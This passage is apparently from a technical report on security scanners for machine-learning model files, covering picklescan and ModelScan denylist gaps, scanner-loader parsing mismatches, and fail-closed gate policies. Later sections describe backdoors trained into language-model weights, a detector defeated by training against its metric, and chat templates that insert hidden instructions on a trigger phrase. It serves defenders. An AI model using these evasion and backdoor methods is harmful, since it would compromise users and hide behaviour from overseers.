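Many later advisories have titles that begin "Picklescan missing detection" and then name a function. GitLab's *GHSA-86cj-95qr-2p4f* (2025) covers a PyTorch function that could execute a second pickle, which picklescan missed before version 0.0.28. GitLab's *GHSA-r8g5-cgf2-4m4m* (2025) covers a NumPy wrapper function that picklescan missed before version 0.0.33. Version 0.0.33 also fixed the omission of a whole module that lets Python code call C functions and change memory directly. GitLab's *GHSA-4675-36f9-wf6r* (2025) describes this omission as more severe than missing the usual wrapper function, because an attacker could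 also use the module to break out of some Python sandboxes.

The worst omission from picklescan's denylist was a standard-library function that takes the name of any other function as text and returns that function. Picklescan allowed it before version 1.0.4, so a pickle could use it to get any forbidden function without importing that function. GitLab's *GHSA-vvpj-8cmc-gx39* (2026) reports that this defeated every entry on the list and gives it the maximum severity score of 10. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-456* warns that forbidding this one function may not be enough, since others in the standard library could do the same. It suggests checking the text that a pickle passes to each function, treating unknown imports as dangerous, or switching to an allowlist.

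Fickling has had the same problem despite its allowlist, because a separate static check relies on a denylist of unsafe modules. In March 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-r48f-3986-4f9c* (2026) reported that three modules were missing from that denylist. Together with a second bug, the omission let a malicious file read private files while Fickling rated it "likely safe". Anyone who chooses a scanner for its allowlist should therefore check which of its functions use the allowlist.

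MITRE, a non-profit organisation that maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, lists this type of flaw as *CWE-184*, "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs". The entry dates from 2006, and its examples come from many kinds of software. One program filtered out web addresses beginning with "http" and "https" but not "ftp". Another stopped users from automatically opening `.EXE` files but accepted Windows shortcuts, which can also start programs. *CWE-184* explains that developers often list only the best-known bad inputs, as a quick fix that doesn't address the underlying problem. It recommends using a denylist only to detect suspicious activity, alongside a mechanism that accepts only known good input.

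Searching for CWE-184 won't find all of picklescan's cases, because the advisories classify them inconsistently. CVE-2025-1716 is labelled CWE-184, but the advisory about the PyTorch function is labelled as a failure to verify where data came from, and the NumPy advisory as loading untrusted data. Sonatype's *CVE-2025-1716* rates the omission of the package installer 5.3, or medium, while GitLab's advisories rate similar omissions 9.8, or critical, though the scores use different versions of the scoring system. An organisation that installed only critical updates could have left the package installer gap open.

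### What undecidability means for a scanner

People sometimes cite a valid theoretical result as proof that malware detection is impossible, but it implies less about denylists than it may seem to.

*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) shows that no detector can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is a virus, meaning a program that infects others. If such a detector existed, an attacker could write a program that runs the detector on itself, then infects other programs if it is cleared and does nothing harmful if it is flagged. The detector would be wrong either way. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.

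Evans explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that similar arguments apply to any interesting kind of malicious behaviour. They apply to pickles too, although the pickle machine has no loops or conditions and listing a file's imports is usually simple. The functions a pickle calls are ordinary programs, and no general method can determine what they will all do with every possible argument.

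A scanner that always gives a verdict and tries to tell harmful behaviour from harmless must therefore be wrong about some files. The theorem doesn't determine how many, and Evans notes that a detector could still be right nearly all the time. The theorem also doesn't make any particular file undetectable. Cohen pointed out that any given virus can be detected by some scheme, although no scheme can detect every virus.

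A scanner can also avoid one kind of error completely by allowing more of the other. Evans's extreme example is a detector that calls everything a virus, which has no false negatives but is useless. An allowlist is a practical version of this approach. The scanner checks only whether every import is on the list, which has a definite answer, rather than predicting what the program will do. This produces some false positives, and the protection still depends on the listed functions being harmless and the scanner finding all the imports.

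Picklescan's list was missing names that an ordinary review could have found, such as that of a package installer. The undecidability theorem rules out a perfect scanner, but it had little to do with these omissions.

### Does a denylist still stop careless attackers?

One argument for using an incomplete denylist is that many attackers are lazy. A denylist scan usually takes seconds, so even a modest number of catches may justify it. Some evidence supports this argument. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that JFrog searched Hugging Face for known exploits and flagged around 100 models. About 20% of them opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can control the victim's computer. JFrog cautioned that other security researchers may have uploaded some of the files, but those files would still have been dangerous to load.

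A search for known exploits can't show how many attackers use other methods, though. Some already do, whether or not they mean to avoid the scanner. In the study by Kellas and colleagues, five of ModelScan's nine misses occurred because the functions used weren't on its list.

CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* quotes a researcher named Zanki, who called denylists "not scalable or adaptable" after the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that picklescan had missed. This case is weaker evidence against denylists themselves, because the way the models' files were built let them evade the scanner.

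Picklescan is free, so any attacker can also test a malicious file before uploading it and try another function if the scanner raises an alarm. Finding another function used to require some knowledge of Python's libraries, but PickleCloak's language model wrote most of the working exploits in that study, and much stronger models are now available. If the victim's scanner is out of date, the search is even easier, because published advisories list the functions that older versions miss.

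The reply is right about the value of alarms. When a model imports a function that runs operating-system commands, there is good reason to block it at the gate until somebody finds out why, and a denylist provides that warning with very little effort. The absence of an alarm is a much weaker reason to trust a file. An organisation that uses picklescan can reduce this weakness by keeping the tool up to date and sending files with "suspicious" imports to a reviewer, though this produces more false positives.

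## When the scanner and the loader read a file differently

Even a complete denylist doesn't help if the scanner looks for forbidden imports in the wrong place. A clean result is valid only if the scanner reads the same bytes as the loader and parses them the same way.

A simple hash check can confirm that the loader receives the same bytes the scanner read. When the gate scans a model, it records a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and the loading program refuses any file whose hash differs. Protect AI recommends scanning models again before deployment in case somebody has tampered with them in storage, and comparing hashes would also reveal such tampering.

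The scanner and the loader are separate programs, and each has to identify the file type, unpack the file and interpret the opcodes inside. If they do any of this differently, there is a parsing mismatch, and the loader may run a pickle that the scanner never examined. An attacker who finds a mismatch can use a payload that calls `eval` or anything else on the denylist, without needing an obscure wrapper function.

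### Identifying the file

Before version 0.0.22, picklescan used file extensions to decide which members of a PyTorch archive were pickles. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-1889* (2025), an attacker could add a second pickle with an unusual extension, and picklescan would ignore it but `torch.load` would still open it.

A later flaw affected plain pickle files with an extension associated with PyTorch, such as `.bin`. Picklescan tried to read such a file as a PyTorch archive and failed. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025) explains that picklescan then stopped with an error instead of trying its ordinary pickle reader. PyTorch identifies a file by its contents, so it still loaded the file. Picklescan 0.0.31 fixed the flaw.

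Examining a file's contents doesn't always reveal its format either. PyTorch recognises one of its formats by an identifying number stored in a pickle. Picklescan looked for the number among the opcodes, while PyTorch loaded the pickle and checked the result. GitLab's *GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2* (2026) reports that an attacker could make a file that PyTorch recognised and picklescan didn't. PyTorch runs code to identify the format, and a static scanner can't copy that step exactly without running the code too.

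Picklescan 1.0.3 fixed this flaw in February 2026. In 2025, Liu and colleagues had described what appears to be the same weakness in both picklescan and ModelScan. GitLab's advisory lists a fixed version only for picklescan.

### Opening the archive

A ZIP archive stores some information about each file it contains twice, once beside the file and once in a directory at the end of the archive. It also stores a checksum, a number used to detect accidental damage. Programs differ in which of these they check. Picklescan used Python's standard `zipfile` module, which is fairly strict. PyTorch has its own ZIP reader, which is more tolerant.

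Strict checking is usually a virtue in security software. In a scanner it creates a gap if the loader is more lenient, because the scanner gives up on files that the loader opens. Picklescan had three flaws of this kind:

- It stopped when an archive gave inconsistent names for the same member. GitLab's *CVE-2025-1944* (2025) lists version 0.0.23 as the fix.
- It stopped at certain settings in a member's header that PyTorch ignores. Sonatype's *CVE-2025-1945* also gives version 0.0.23 as the fix.
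- It stopped at a wrong checksum and returned no results for the archive. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10156* (2025) says that version 0.0.31 fixed this. JFrog traced the mismatch to an option, used by default in every build of PyTorch, that turns the checksum test off.

Sonatype recommended a more relaxed ZIP reader that would keep reading past irregularities. By version 0.0.29, picklescan's source code included a file named `relaxed_zipfile.py`, but the checksum flaw remained for two more versions. A relaxed reader has to tolerate everything that PyTorch tolerates, and its developers learn about the remaining differences as people report them.

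There are two ways to avoid this chase. The scanner can let the framework itself open the archive, as the DITTO design does, or the gate can refuse every archive that a strict reader rejects. The second option is much easier to build and doesn't require knowing how PyTorch handles each irregularity, but it also blocks harmless irregular archives.

### Interpreting the opcodes

Once it has the right pickle, the scanner still has to find the imports. For STACK_GLOBAL, picklescan and ModelScan search the earlier opcodes for the module and function names. Liu and colleagues found that both scanners searched too short a range. If either name lay outside that range, the scanner raised an error and stopped, while the loader, which takes the names from a real stack, continued.

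GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025) reports that the flaw also affected Hugging Face's online pickle scanners. Picklescan version 0.0.27 fixed it. The advisory gives no fixed version for ModelScan, so a company that uses ModelScan should make sure its gate blocks a file when ModelScan reports an error. The shared flaw is also a reason not to treat results from picklescan and ModelScan as independent.

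GitLab classifies the flaw as loading untrusted data. VulnCheck's *picklescan* calls it an "Unchecked Error Condition", which is more useful to a maintainer because it identifies the mistake in the scanner. OSV's *CVE-2025-71325* (2026) shows that the flaw received a CVE number, the standard identifier for published vulnerabilities, only in June 2026, ten months after GitLab published its advisory. A team that tracked only CVE numbers would have missed the flaw during those ten months.

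Other mismatches come from Python, which includes three programs that read pickles: a loader written in Python, a faster loader written in C, and `pickletools`, which only lists the opcodes. Pickle has no official specification to settle which one is right when they disagree. Applegate and Kellas (2026), in *PickleFuzzer*, searched for such disagreements automatically. Every public pickle scanner they know of relies on `pickletools`.

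Their tool generated random but valid pickles, normally of up to 20 opcodes, and gave each one to all three programs. It recorded a disagreement when one program stopped with an error and another didn't, or when the two loaders ended with different objects in memory. In a week of testing, over 42 million files caused errors in some programs but not others. Together with the memory differences, these errors represented only 13 distinct disagreements. A 12-hour run with much larger inputs found one more. The tool found each of the 14 within the first ten minutes of a run.

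Four of these differences could get a malicious file past a scanner, because `pickletools` rejected a file that at least one loader accepted. In one case, `pickletools` accepted numbers only in decimal notation, while the loaders also accepted other notations. Applegate and Kellas used this difference to make a test file that ran operating-system commands through a forbidden function. Picklescan's summary contained no alert about it.

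A researcher who spent about 60 hours looking for disagreements by hand found 14, the same number as the tool, and ten of them were the same. Each method missed four that the other found, and the tool doesn't test damaged pickles at all, so there are probably more disagreements than the 18 found in total.

Python's developers had fixed three of the four dangerous disagreements when the paper appeared in May 2026. The fixes are in Python itself, so whoever maintains picklescan has to update the Python version it runs on as well as the scanner. This may be awkward for ModelScan users, because its documentation lists no version later than Python 3.12. They should check whether their Python version has received the fixes.

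### A flaw that only looks like a parsing mismatch

JFrog announced CVE-2025-10157 alongside the extension and checksum flaws described above as another way around picklescan, but it isn't a parsing mismatch. NVD's *CVE-2025-10157 Detail* (2025) attributes it to the exact matching of module names, the denylist weakness that let submodules through. Picklescan correctly extracted the import from the file but rated it only "suspicious". Version 0.0.31 fixed the flaw.

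A parsing mismatch often leaves a trace that a gate can act on, such as an error message or a skipped file. In this case, the scan finished normally, and the only trace was the lower rating.

Picklescan 1.0.3 and later versions contain the fixes for all the picklescan flaws in this section that have an advisory.

### Twenty-two routes to a pickle

The advisories describe mismatches that somebody happened to find and report. Liu and colleagues looked for them systematically, in the same study in which they searched for wrapper functions. They started from the public loading functions of popular machine-learning frameworks and used a code-analysis tool to trace every chain of calls that ended in Python's pickle loader. Five frameworks had such chains. The researchers then read the code by hand to find out which files could trigger them, and counted 22 routes:

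| How the file stores the pickle | Routes | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 1 | NumPy, joblib, PyTorch |
| In an archive | 2 | NumPy, PyTorch, Keras, NeMo |
| Compressed | 6 | joblib |
| In a compressed archive | 1 | PyTorch |
| Compressed, then in an archive | 6 | NeMo |
| In an archive inside another archive | 4 | PyTorch, Keras, NeMo |
| In an archive inside a compressed archive | 2 | PyTorch |

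NeMo is NVIDIA's toolkit for building speech and language models. The PyTorch rows include TorchServe, which runs PyTorch models on servers and packs a model file into an archive of its own.

Many of these routes exist for ordinary reasons. Joblib offers compression because models are large, and a data scientist who turns it on will produce a file that a scanner may not be able to read. In version 1.6, PyTorch stopped saving models in an older archive format, but it can still load files in that format because people have kept them.

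The researchers tested each of the 22 routes with a file that called one of the best-known forbidden functions. Any of the four scanners would have flagged the function in a plain pickle, but all four missed it on 19 routes. Protect AI's online scanner covered the most routes, but that was only three, and some only in part. Even with ordinary ZIP archives, ModelScan found the pickle in a PyTorch archive but missed it in a Keras one.

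The problem is less varied than the figure of 19 suggests. Joblib's six compression methods account for 12 of the 22 routes, because the researchers counted them once for joblib and again inside NeMo's archives. A scanner that could unpack those six formats and look inside NeMo's archives would cover more than half of the list. But a defender still has to cover every route that the company's own frameworks accept, because an attacker needs only one.

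Changing either the scanner or the loader can close a route. After Liu and colleagues reported their findings, Protect AI acknowledged the problems with nested archives and compressed joblib files and updated its online scanner. Keras closed its nested route in version 3.9.0. The TorchServe team replied that loading PyTorch files from inside its archives was an intended feature. NVIDIA closed the NeMo-to-joblib route but postponed closing the NeMo-to-PyTorch route by a year, because the company was "currently unable to remediate it without rendering the application unusable".

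PyTorch's newer default refuses unlisted imports, which makes some of these routes less dangerous. But NeMo explicitly turns that default off to keep existing models working. A company therefore can't assume that a route is safe because the underlying framework has a safe default.

### Nine ways to stop a scanner

In the second part of the search, Liu and colleagues looked for ways to make a scanner stop with an error. They listed the places where the code of picklescan, ModelScan and their dependencies raises an error. For each, they tried to build a file that triggered the error but still loaded in the real framework. Nine attempts succeeded. Two triggered errors in code shared by picklescan and ModelScan, one in code specific to ModelScan, and six in Python's `zipfile` module.

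Seven of the nine worked against all four scanners, including the two online services. At least four of those seven must have been ZIP errors, since only three of the nine had another cause. The researchers tested picklescan 0.0.26, which already included fixes for inconsistent names and unusual header settings. Those fixes evidently left other irregularities that had the same effect.

Liu and colleagues count a scanner error as a successful evasion because the scanner raises no alarm about the payload. That is realistic for a person looking at a model's page on a hub. A company's gate can be stricter and block the file, because a scan that stops with an error has not produced a clean result.

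### Why a damaged file can still run its payload

A pickle file that is too damaged to scan can often still run code when loaded, because the pickle machine doesn't check the whole file before it starts executing opcodes. If a payload comes before the damage, it has already run by the time the loader reaches the damage and reports an error.

ReversingLabs tested this after finding malicious models with broken pickles on Hugging Face, a case it named nullifAI. It made a pickle that wrote a short text file, then damaged a copy of the pickle just before its end. Picklescan flagged the intact version. For the damaged copy, it reported an error and no dangerous functions, because it checked that a pickle was valid before looking for forbidden imports. Python also reported an error when ReversingLabs loaded the damaged copy, but the pickle had already written the text file.

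Hugging Face then changed picklescan so that it could identify threats in broken pickles. A scanner can do this by reporting the imports it found before the error, along with the error itself. If the loader stops at the same point, this list is complete. But if the loader parses the file differently, it may continue past that point and reach further imports. A partial list can therefore be enough to show that a file is dangerous, but not that it is safe.

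Engineers should also be careful with models that won't load. The error looks like a bad download, so people naturally try again or send the file to a colleague. But if the file is an unscanned pickle from a stranger, its payload may have run before the error appeared. Anyone who loads a file that failed its scan to find out what is wrong with it should do so only on an isolated computer.

### Failing open and failing closed

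If a gate fails open when a scan breaks down, an attacker only has to cause an error, not hide the payload. A gate that fails closed blocks the file until somebody resolves the problem.

Failing closed would have stopped many of the malicious files described above before anyone knew about the flaws. Picklescan ended with an error on the file with the misleading extension, in all three archive cases and when it couldn't find the names. Failing closed would not have helped against the hidden second pickle, because picklescan completed that scan without detecting that it had skipped anything important. JFrog advises removing a model at once if its scan fails for any reason, and stopping it from spreading inside the company.

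Some programs fail open because of how they handle a scanner's exit code. Docs.rs' *securegit 0.8.5* contains the source code of a small open-source tool that can run ModelScan. When ModelScan returns code 3, meaning it received no supported files, the tool returns an empty list of findings, and a comment in the code describes this as "not an error". That is reasonable for a folder with no models, but a completed scan that finds nothing produces the same empty list, so a gate that relied on it would accept a model in an unsupported format. The tool does report code 2, a failed scan, as an error.

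Other products report scan errors separately. According to Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration*, the model scanner ModelAudit has a separate exit code for scan errors, including timeouts. Palo Alto Networks' *Viewing Scan Results* describes a log that records each model as "allowed", "blocked" or "error", where "error" means that the scan reached no verdict. The log also counts skipped files, and a gate should check that count even when the result is "allowed".

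A pipeline needs a rule for each of five outcomes:

| Outcome | What is known about the file | What the pipeline should do |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The scanner finished and found nothing forbidden | Let the file continue if the scanner skipped no model files; record the hash and the scanner's version |
| Flagged | The scanner found a forbidden import or another sign of danger | Block it and send it to a reviewer |
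| Scan error | Nothing reliable, even if the report lists no findings | Block it, download a fresh copy and try a different scanner; if the problem remains, send it to a reviewer |
| Unsupported type | Nobody has examined it | Block it, unless it is a type that the company has decided to accept without a scan |
| Timed out | The scanner may have examined only part of it | Block it and retry once with more time; after a second timeout, treat it as a scan error |

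A gate that blocked every file the scanner couldn't read would block almost every model, because a model's folder usually contains a description, a licence and some settings. The company can list a few plain-text types that may pass without a scan. The gate should recognise these by their contents, because relying on extensions would repeat the flaw in picklescan.

When one scanner returns an error, a clean result from a second scanner is useful only if the second reads files differently. ModelScan and picklescan are poor checks on each other's errors because they have shared parsing flaws and both depend on `pickletools`. If no suitable scanner is available, the reviewer can ask the publisher for a safetensors version, which removes the need to determine what the pickle contains.

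### What blocking on errors costs

Harmless files cause errors too. Corgea's *Picklescan*, a copy of the advisory on the checksum flaw, uses a public model from Jina AI as its example. Picklescan's scan of that model on Hugging Face ended with an error. Nothing in the advisory suggests that the model was malicious, but a gate that failed closed would have blocked it.

The benchmark by Lan and colleagues gives some idea of the trade-off, although its files were synthetic. ModelScan left so many groups without a verdict that failing open would have let through 69% of the malicious groups, and failing closed would have blocked 31% of the harmless ones. Few companies would keep a gate that blocked that many harmless models, so a company that plans to fail closed should first run the scanner on the models it already uses and count the errors.

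JFrog warns that overly strict allowlists slow developers, cause missed deadlines and encourage people to bypass or disable the check. The same could happen with a gate that blocks on errors and gives the engineer no way to resolve them. Quarantining the file is better in this respect than deleting it, as long as the engineer can see why the scan failed and who will deal with it.

The gate should also distinguish a problem with one file from a failure of the scanner. Palo Alto Networks' log has one code for a model that the scanner couldn't find and another for an internal error. With a free scanner, a company can get similar information by regularly scanning a small harmless file and a known bad one. If either gives the wrong result, the scanner needs repair, and sending every blocked model to a reviewer would waste time.

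During an outage, the gate can continue to accept models whose hashes match an earlier clean result and hold only new or changed files. This keeps existing services running without letting in unscanned files. But the earlier results should expire when a new scanner version fixes a parsing flaw, because the old version may have cleared a file that it didn't read properly.

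## What a clean result does not cover

A scanner could pass a harmful model even if its denylist were complete and it read every file exactly as the loader does. The harm may come from outside the file, through a second download or a package on the user's computer. It may also come from weights or text inside the file that contain no forbidden import.

### A second model fetched during loading

In March 2025, JFrog described `zpbrent/transfo-xl`, a model on Hugging Face that the hub marked as safe. When somebody loads it, the file calls a function in `transformers`, a popular library for language models. That function downloads and loads a second model, which contains the payload.

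The second model is easy to detect because it names one of the best-known functions for running operating-system commands. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested five open-source tools on it, and all five flagged it. A gate would probably have stopped it, but the loading program downloads the model directly from the hub, so it never reaches the gate.

Adding the fetching function to the denylist would catch the first file. But a reviewer who then checked the second model and found it harmless could not rely on that result, because its publisher can replace it at any time without changing the first file or its hash. A company can avoid the problem by letting the computers that load models download only from its internal mirror, where every file must pass the gate. JFrog sells a proxy that works this way and says it would have blocked the second model.

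### Code shipped beside the model

Many model repositories also contain Python files, which the loading library may run. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (2026) examined five platforms and found about 45,000 repositories that run code when a model is loaded. It also found widespread confusion among developers about "trust flags", the settings that let users allow such code to run.

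A scanner that looks for imports in pickles doesn't examine ordinary source code, but running such code is the normal way to load a model on PyTorch Hub. According to Digregorio and colleagues, the hub's loading function downloads a repository from GitHub and executes its code, and the hub does no automatic scanning.

The 45,000 repositories aren't all malicious. A new type of model often needs its own code, and most of these files presumably contain only that. But anyone who allows the code to run is installing a stranger's software, and a clean scan of the weights file doesn't show whether that software is safe. A company should review the code as it would any other outside software and pin the version it reviewed, so that the publisher's later changes don't reach its computers unnoticed.

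### A package that changes what a name means

A scan result relies on an import's name referring to the usual code, but the loader fetches whatever currently has that name on the local computer.

Pradhan and colleagues exploited this assumption in July 2026. In their most evasive attack, the victim installs a package that replaces a trusted class with an altered one. The model file then imports the class under its usual name. An allowlist doesn't help, because the name is on it. PyTorch's restricted loader accepted most of the files for the same reason, and none of Hugging Face's scanners flagged the sample the researchers uploaded.

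The attack works only if the victim installs the package. Pradhan and colleagues consider this realistic because some model pages ask users to install packages, usually listed in a file named `requirements.txt`. They found 31 such files in the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories, or about 1%. A search of the whole hub returned at least 1,000.

A stronger reason not to overrate the attack is that installing an attacker's package already lets the attacker run code, with or without a model. The model file mainly helps hide the attack by splitting it between two items that are checked by different tools, if at all.

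Two simpler versions of the attack use an unfamiliar module, either from a package index or from a file beside the model, instead of replacing a trusted one. Both also require the victim to turn off PyTorch's restricted loader, which some legitimate publishers ask users to do.

Pradhan and colleagues modified Fickling and PyTorch's loader to check the Python environment for tampering, and they recommend that hubs also scan dependency lists. Companies that install packages only from a reviewed list already have much of this protection. They should apply the same rule to packages that a model page lists as required, and the gate's log should record which packages were present when the model passed.

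### Flaws in the loading framework

A file can also attack a bug in the program that opens it. The six vulnerabilities that Digregorio and colleagues found were in Keras and Skops:

| Flaw | Class of weakness | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550 | Keras accepted functions from unrelated Python modules as parts of a model | Keras 3.9 |
| CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 | A model could misuse Keras's own internal functions, even to turn off safe mode | Keras 3.11.3 includes the fix |
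| CVE-2025-9905 | Keras silently ignored safe mode for older H5 files | Keras 3.11.3 |
| CVE-2025-54413 | Skops did not check which part of an approved object a file would use | Skops 0.12.0 |
| CVE-2025-54412 | Skops checked one function name and used another | Skops 0.12.0 |
| CVE-2025-54886 | A Skops documentation tool silently opened some files as joblib pickles | Skops 0.13.0 |

(The second row is a single vulnerability with two CVE numbers.)

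A scanner can't have a specific rule for a flaw that nobody has reported, but its developers can add one once the flaw is public. The researchers' test on Hugging Face took place several weeks after the flaws became public and used undisguised exploits, so it shows whether the hub's scanners had such rules. Besides the six exploits, the researchers uploaded five Keras models for comparison: one with a malicious Lambda layer and four harmless models, two with a Lambda layer that did nothing and two with no Lambda layer.

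| Scanner | Malicious files flagged (of 7) | Harmless files flagged (of 4) | Result for the two malicious Skops archives |
|---|---|---|---|
| picklescan | 0 | 0 | "not a pickle" |
| ClamAV | 0 | 0 | "No issue" |
| Protect AI | 3 | 2 | "No issue" |
| JFrog | 3 | 2 | "not a model" |
| Hugging Face's combined label | 4 | 2 | "Safe" |

Only one of the seven malicious files was a pickle, which helps explain why picklescan detected none of them. That file had the extension `.skops`, which picklescan does not associate with pickle.

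Protect AI's three detections differ in value. It recognised the exploit for CVE-2025-1550 after adding rules, and Hugging Face's announcement of those rules cited this flaw as an example. It rated the second Keras exploit "suspicious" only because the file contained a Lambda layer, and it gave the same rating to both models whose Lambda layers did nothing. The third was the pickle. JFrog's three detections were the pickle and the two malicious Lambda layers.

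None of the scanners supported Skops. Protect AI had no rules for the format but still returned "No issue" for both Skops archives, the same result it gave for harmless Keras models that it could read. A person looking at the page could not tell the two cases apart.

Seven files are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the scanners may have improved since 2025. Either way, updating the framework is a better defence than scanning for known exploits. An up-to-date copy of Skops blocks all three Skops exploits, however the file is labelled. But many users don't update. After Keras 3.9.0 was released with important security fixes, versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer ones. Download counts don't show how many people load untrusted models with those versions, but whoever runs the gate should at least know which version their own company uses.

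### Behaviour trained into the weights

A model can do harm without running any unexpected code. An attacker can train a backdoor into it, so that it behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then gives wrong answers or writes insecure programs. Converting the model to safetensors removes the pickle but keeps the backdoor, because the backdoor consists of ordinary weights.

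Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats malicious code and backdoors as separate problems, and recommends malware scanning only for the first. Picklescan and ModelScan don't look for backdoors at all. A few research tools do, and the best-tested of them is Microsoft's own. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe how it searches a language model for triggers:

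1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and lets it continue writing. Models with a backdoor tend to repeat examples from the data that taught it to them, often including the trigger. The scanner does this with 510 different settings.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in the results.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary questions and combines three measurements into a score: whether the model processes the piece almost separately from the question, whether its output becomes unusually predictable, and how far the output departs from its normal answer.
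4. It tries the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that had learned to write insecure code, a harder case because the output varies.

These results are good, but the test was narrow. At least 39 of the 41 models had the same trigger and the same fixed sentence, so the test covered few kinds of backdoor. The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the true rate could still be as high as about 20%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner may miss other types of backdoor and recommends using it as one defence among several.

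The first step depends on the model revealing its training examples, and some models may reveal few. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a model whose trigger was a tone of obsession with a fictional world, not a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This suggests that triggers without fixed wording are harder to find this way, but the test used simpler sampling than Microsoft's scanner, so it doesn't show that the full scanner would fail.

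*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes another approach, which reads a model's weights without running it. The method compares a suspect model with the trusted model it was adapted from. For every token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token. It then compares the results with those from about five clean adaptations of the trusted model, because the raw measurements look much alike even in unrelated clean models. The highest-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models.

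Khilar then showed that an attacker who knows what the method measures can defeat it by training the model to keep that measurement low. The method found the trigger in none of eight models trained this way, and their backdoors still worked every time.

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a third scanner on 22 models. It labelled four of the five models with backdoors "backdoored", and the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". A gate that blocked only models labelled "backdoored" would have caught four backdoors without a false alarm. But the scanner gave no model a clean result, so it can't be used to show that a model is safe to admit. Tanveer developed the scanner on the same 22 models, and it may do worse on others.

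Tools that analyse a model's weights for hidden behaviour may remain unreliable on the largest models. According to Khilar, TrojAI, a US government programme that studied the detection of such behaviour, concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, 2026) also discusses "natural" Trojans, which are trigger-like weaknesses in models that nobody has tampered with. A detector may flag these too, which makes alarms harder to interpret.

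Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from every efficient test of the weights, at least in certain kinds of network. The proofs don't cover backdoors added by training on poisoned examples, the case that Khilar and Microsoft address.

### Instructions hidden in chat templates

A chat template is a small program that arranges a conversation in the format a language model expects. It runs every time somebody uses the model. GGUF files store the template as text beside the weights, and anyone can edit that text and upload the file again.

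In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) left the model weights unchanged but altered the chat templates to insert a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contained a certain phrase. In tests on 18 models, the phrase reduced factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, and without it the models performed as before. The danger is greater when a model can act for its user. In one demonstration, a web-browsing agent leaked a person's full payment details. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes the same basic method, in which the template adds the attacker's instruction to the standing instructions the model receives before the conversation.

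Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, and its scans raised no warnings. The models' templates contained only ordinary text and standard template features, so there was nothing in them for the scanners to flag.

JFrog claims to detect GGUF models that run code during use. This can happen when a template goes beyond its intended role and runs Python, which a flaw in the `llama-cpp-python` library, CVE-2024-34359, allowed until version 0.2.72. The fix stops such code, but a template that adds a sentence to a prompt is a different threat. The fix doesn't prevent that, because templates are meant to add text.

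Templates are at least readable, unlike weights. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that compares a template with the original publisher's version and shows any added lines. Companies often customise templates for good reasons, though, and the tool flags those changes too. Fogel and colleagues also propose a scanner that flags templates that check the user's message for specific text and then add instructions of their own. The scanner's rules would have flagged both of their poisoned files, but they wrote the rules knowing what the files contained, and they expect that a careful attacker could disguise the pattern. They had warned Hugging Face and LM Studio, but neither had promised a fix when the paper appeared.

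A single company may find it easier to keep an allowlist of chat templates. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct chat templates. A company that uses a few model families could review their templates once, record the hashes and send any new template to a reviewer.

### What "no issues found" asserts

"No issues found" means that a particular version of a scanner, on a particular date, finished reading the parts of a file it recognised and found nothing that matched its rules. A hub's label may mean even less. For the Skops archives, "No issue" meant only that no rule applied.

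People may take a clean result to mean more than it does. In a survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of 53 experienced respondents felt more comfortable with a hub that had scanners. The researchers also showed respondents code that loaded a Keras model, first with safe mode off and then with it on. With safe mode on, average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 on a ten-point scale, and the number worried about arbitrary code fell from 44 to 8.

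The survey had only 53 respondents, recruited through social media and professional contacts, so the researchers call the findings indicative. Only nine worked mainly in cybersecurity. The questions measured comfort, not behaviour, and did not cover what respondents thought "Safe" meant. Feeling somewhat safer on a hub with scanners is reasonable, since scanners do catch some malicious files. The survey therefore shows that scanning reassures people, but not how many of them trust it too much.

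Digregorio and colleagues want hubs to use labels that match what the scanners can actually establish. For a model that picklescan has passed, such a label might be:

> **No known dangerous imports found in 1 file**
>
> On 1 December 2026, picklescan 1.0.4 finished scanning `pytorch_model.bin` and found no imports on its denylist and one unrecognised import. The scan did not cover the Python code in this repository, the packages it requires, or anything the model downloads while loading. Nobody has tested the model for hidden behaviour. This result applies only to the file with the hash shown below. Your loading software should be updated before you open the file.

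The heading of a scan result has to be accurate on its own, because many people will read nothing else. It should include what the scanner looked for and how many files it read, but not the word "safe". If the scanner doesn't support the format, the heading should be "Not examined", without a green tick. An unfinished scan should have a heading such as "Scan incomplete", so that nobody mistakes it for a clean result.

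## How evasions were found and fixed, 2021 to 2026

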